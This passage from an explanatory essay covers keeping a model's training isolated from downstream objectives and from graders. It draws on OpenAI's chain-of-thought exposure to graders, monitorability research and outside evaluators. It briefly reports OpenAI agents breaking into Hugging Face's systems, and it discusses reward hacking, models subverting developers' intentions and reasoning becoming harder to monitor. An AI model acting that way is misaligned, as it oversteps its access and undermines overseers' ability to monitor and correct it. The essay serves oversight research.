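When developers are tempted to reopen A, they usually have a good reason, such as a bug. Suppose A's code has two faults, one that raises $a$ by 1 and one that lowers it by 1, so they cancel and $a$ is 3. B performs badly, so the developers look for the cause and fix the first fault. $a$ falls to 2, B's loss drops from 4 to 1, and they stop looking. The repair was genuine, but the developers started and stopped looking for bugs because of B's loss. If they had fixed both faults, $a$ would have stayed at 3.

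### Questions across the boundary

The two teams can rarely work without any communication. A's engineers may need to know, for example, whether B can read A's output format. The fifth rule is to limit and record queries, meaning any information about B that reaches someone who can still change A.

In the earlier example of the developer who tried changes one after another, each yes-or-no answer about B's loss lowered the expected value of $a$ by about 0.1. A limit of three answers would have kept it at about 2.70, compared with 2.00 after ten. But limiting the number of answers is not enough if the options are far apart, because a single answer can decide between a copy with $a = 1$ and one with $a = 3$. An error message or a loss curve also contains much more information than a yes or no.

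The log should record what each person asked and what they changed afterwards. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts of AI agents' activity where nobody can edit them later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, and the same storage would suit a query log. The log won't include informal conversations, though, which is a reason to have different people work on A and B.

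### The final test

The last rule is to keep one test whose result leads to no further change in A. If developers respond to a bad result by changing A, the test becomes part of development and they need a new one. A team that expects several attempts can prepare several sealed tests and open one per attempt. The last result is then a valid measurement, but the developers have still learned from every earlier failure that A did not suit B.

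### Leaving out one rule at a time

With all six rules in force, $a$ ends at 3 whatever B's loss is. The table shows what can happen when developers leave out one rule, both with B's original loss and with a replacement loss.

| Missing rule | What happens | $a$ if B's loss is $(a-1)^2$ | $a$ if B's loss is $(a-5)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A trains alone | 3 | 3 |
| Separate parameters and optimizer | B's gradient reaches A | 2 | 4 |
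| Fixed data | B avoids all the values it does not want | 1 | 5 |
| A's own measures | A developer picks the best of five penalties for B | 1 | 3 |
| Freezing | A developer returns to A's saved copies and picks the best for B | 1.08 | About 3 |
| Query limit | A developer gets ten yes-or-no answers about B's loss | 2.00 on average | 4.00 on average |
| Untouched final test | The system fails, and a developer halves the share of unwanted values | 2 | 4 |

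These sizes are particular to the example. In a real system, the worst omission depends on how much each channel can change.

### The decision to deploy

A company that follows all six rules still has to decide whether to use the result. Suppose it freezes A, builds B on top of it, and keeps A only if the complete system works. B's performance then helps select the version of A that people use.

The objection is correct about deployed models. The decision doesn't change A's parameters, so the process that produced A still meets the strict definition. But that definition covers every A the process might produce, while users see only those that somebody approved.

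One reply is that a single recorded decision carries very little information. It is at most one bit, and it gives nobody directions for changing A. How strongly it selects depends on how often the company says yes:

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{approved}) \le \frac{P(\text{flaw})}{P(\text{approved})}.$$

Suppose finished versions of $a$ vary around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the company approves those with the lowest values, which suit B best. The table also shows how common a hidden flaw could become among approved versions if 1% of all versions had it.

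| Share approved | Strength of selection | Expected $a$ when approved | Largest possible share with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 2.90 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 2.60 | 2% |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 2.12 | 10% |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 1.67 | 100% |

The reply is strong for a company that approves nearly everything it finishes, but weaker for one that rejects most of its candidates, because the version it approves has been selected from many. IT之家 reports that OpenAI suggests letting each of several senior managers veto a training run. If three of them each independently refused one run in five, about half of the runs would go ahead.

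A company could avoid selecting A this way by approving A on its own tests and replacing only B if the complete system failed. This works if B can adapt, but it wastes effort when the fault lies in A. The company would still need the power to refuse a dangerous system, whichever module was to blame.

### When a little influence is too much

Small decisions add up if each new version starts from the last approved recipe. With the same spread of 0.5, a company that approves only changes that help B would lower $a$ by about 0.4 per approved version, to about 1.8 after three versions. Each decision looks harmless on its own, so the log has to cover the whole series of versions.

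If A's developers know that the company will drop the project unless B works, they may design A to suit B from the start. They can do this knowing only B's objective, without seeing any of B's results, so limiting queries about those results does not prevent it. Keeping the objective from A's developers would prevent it, but they might then build something B cannot use.

The opposite case is an influence that is very weak but acts very often. OpenAI discovered that some graders had seen the chain of thought during the training of several of its recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of trajectories (recorded attempts at a task). OpenAI measured no clear effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well monitors could read the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and said the evidence removed about 80% of the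 concern the discovery would otherwise have raised.

The remaining concern is that a small effect could add up over a large training run. Graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of trajectories, so nobody would notice if seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. If training used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood supposes it might have, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens. That is possibly more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines. This estimate assumes that a weak influence on many trajectories has the same total effect as a strong influence on proportionally fewer. Theory supports this assumption for simple policy gradients with small learning rates, and Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it.

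OpenAI's experiments are somewhat reassuring. All but one applied the pressure to more samples than it had affected in any released model, and the properties the company studied did not change substantially. Redwood found this compelling for those properties but noted that others could be more sensitive. For example, a model might stop making rare remarks about misaligned goals. Determining how much influence is too much requires measuring the particular property the boundary is meant to protect.

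### What isolation costs

In the one-number system, the total loss is 8 with isolation and 6 with joint training. The difference disappears if B can add a number of its own to $a$, because B can then reach a loss of zero with $a$ still at 3. Isolation therefore adds little to the total loss when B can make up for what A does not provide. That isn't always possible, as Ye and Tang found when they froze parts of their networks, and as Driess and colleagues found when they did the same.

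A frozen module can also become outdated. If B learns to go only where the camera records 1s, an A that still predicts 3 has a squared error of 4 on every observation. Retraining A on the new recordings would remove the error but also let B's behaviour set $a$ to 1.

Separate modules need their own training runs, data and tests, which all cost money. Some figures exist for a related kind of boundary, which limits what a model can reach rather than which objectives shape it. OpenAI tightened its research environments after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research. Expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covered. OpenAI's *Managing frontier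 AI risk* (2026) says the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. An objective-level boundary could take more or less time and money.

Losing the chance to learn from failure may be the hardest drawback to accept. After incidents with a model designed to work for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into new evaluations. Improving the model's results on these evaluations also made it safer once deployed. A strict rule against reopening would have prevented this.

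A reasonable compromise is to let developers reopen A after a serious failure, but to treat each reopening as an exception. They record the reason, count the reopening as a query, give the new version its own name and evaluate it on a sealed test. They give up full isolation, but they can still state how often B's results influenced A.

Another option is to use gradient routing, which lets the unwanted influence into the model and removes it later. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) applies this to attempts that a monitor flagged as cheating. The method could prevent even cheating that the monitor missed, though the paper tests only small models and simple monitors. This approach still does not isolate the model from the monitor, because the monitor's verdicts determine which attempts update the parameters that remain.

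### Sealed tests in competitions

Competitions such as those on Kaggle come closest to following the last two rules. The organizer keeps the private test data and usually limits how often entrants can submit. Entrants must commit to their final entries before they see the private scores. Compliance is fairly easy to check because the organizer controls the data and runs the scoring. However, entrants can get around a submission limit with extra accounts.

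Keeping the data private protects much less than a full boundary would. Like the Ladder, it protects the measurement, but entrants can still train and tune however they like, so their models are not isolated from the competition's objective. The protection also lasts for only one competition, because once the results are out, anyone can copy the winning methods in the next one.

### OpenAI's stated practices

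OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star".

Several guidelines correspond to parts of a boundary between a model's reasoning and the graders that reward it. The Indian Express reports that graders should not see the chain of thought, which addresses the reward channel. People and AI agents should also review the training data. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

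Even when graders can't see a model's reasoning, other factors still influence it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text better before reinforcement learning or have certain architectures. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can also make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect signs of how hard a model is to monitor, but a company that selects for capability could make its models harder to monitor without showing their reasoning to a grader.

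*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. This is sensible, but it makes monitorability another score to select on. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) keeps the monitor out of training by rewarding reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. But if a company kept adjusting the method until its own monitors did well, those monitors would influence training through the outer loop of adjustments.

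OpenAI deliberately keeps the selection channel open. According to its *How we measure alignment*, signs of misalignment during training help it decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. When an audit finds a failure that existing tests miss, the company builds a new test from it and uses that test to compare models and try out fixes. This is a good way to correct known problems, but the test can then no longer serve as an untouched final test.

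Outsiders can check very little of this independently. Redwood Research found OpenAI's account of the exposed reasoning reasonable for readers who trust the company, but not convincing for those who assume the company reports evidence selectively. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. OpenAI now has an automatic system for detecting exposed reasoning, which makes the rule about graders easier to check from inside the company, but the reasons for changing a run are much harder to check.

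### Outside evaluators

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the organizations' access can include source code, saved copies of models, and training and evaluation data, depending on the assessment. With such access, an evaluator could check whether two modules share parameters, what a grader receives, and where a data set came from.

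The agreed assessments, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cover only part of this. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, so its work bears on rewards and training data. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will first assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and in early 2027 it hopes to study how test results inform release decisions. That study would come closest to examining the deployment decision as a form of selection.

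Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. This may make the models safer, but it also creates a new way for an evaluator's results to influence the next model.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat. That chat is likely to contain developers' reasons for keeping one run and dropping another. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals limit its conclusions.

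These arrangements depend largely on companies' cooperation. The UK government's AI Security Institute plans to help develop technical standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.
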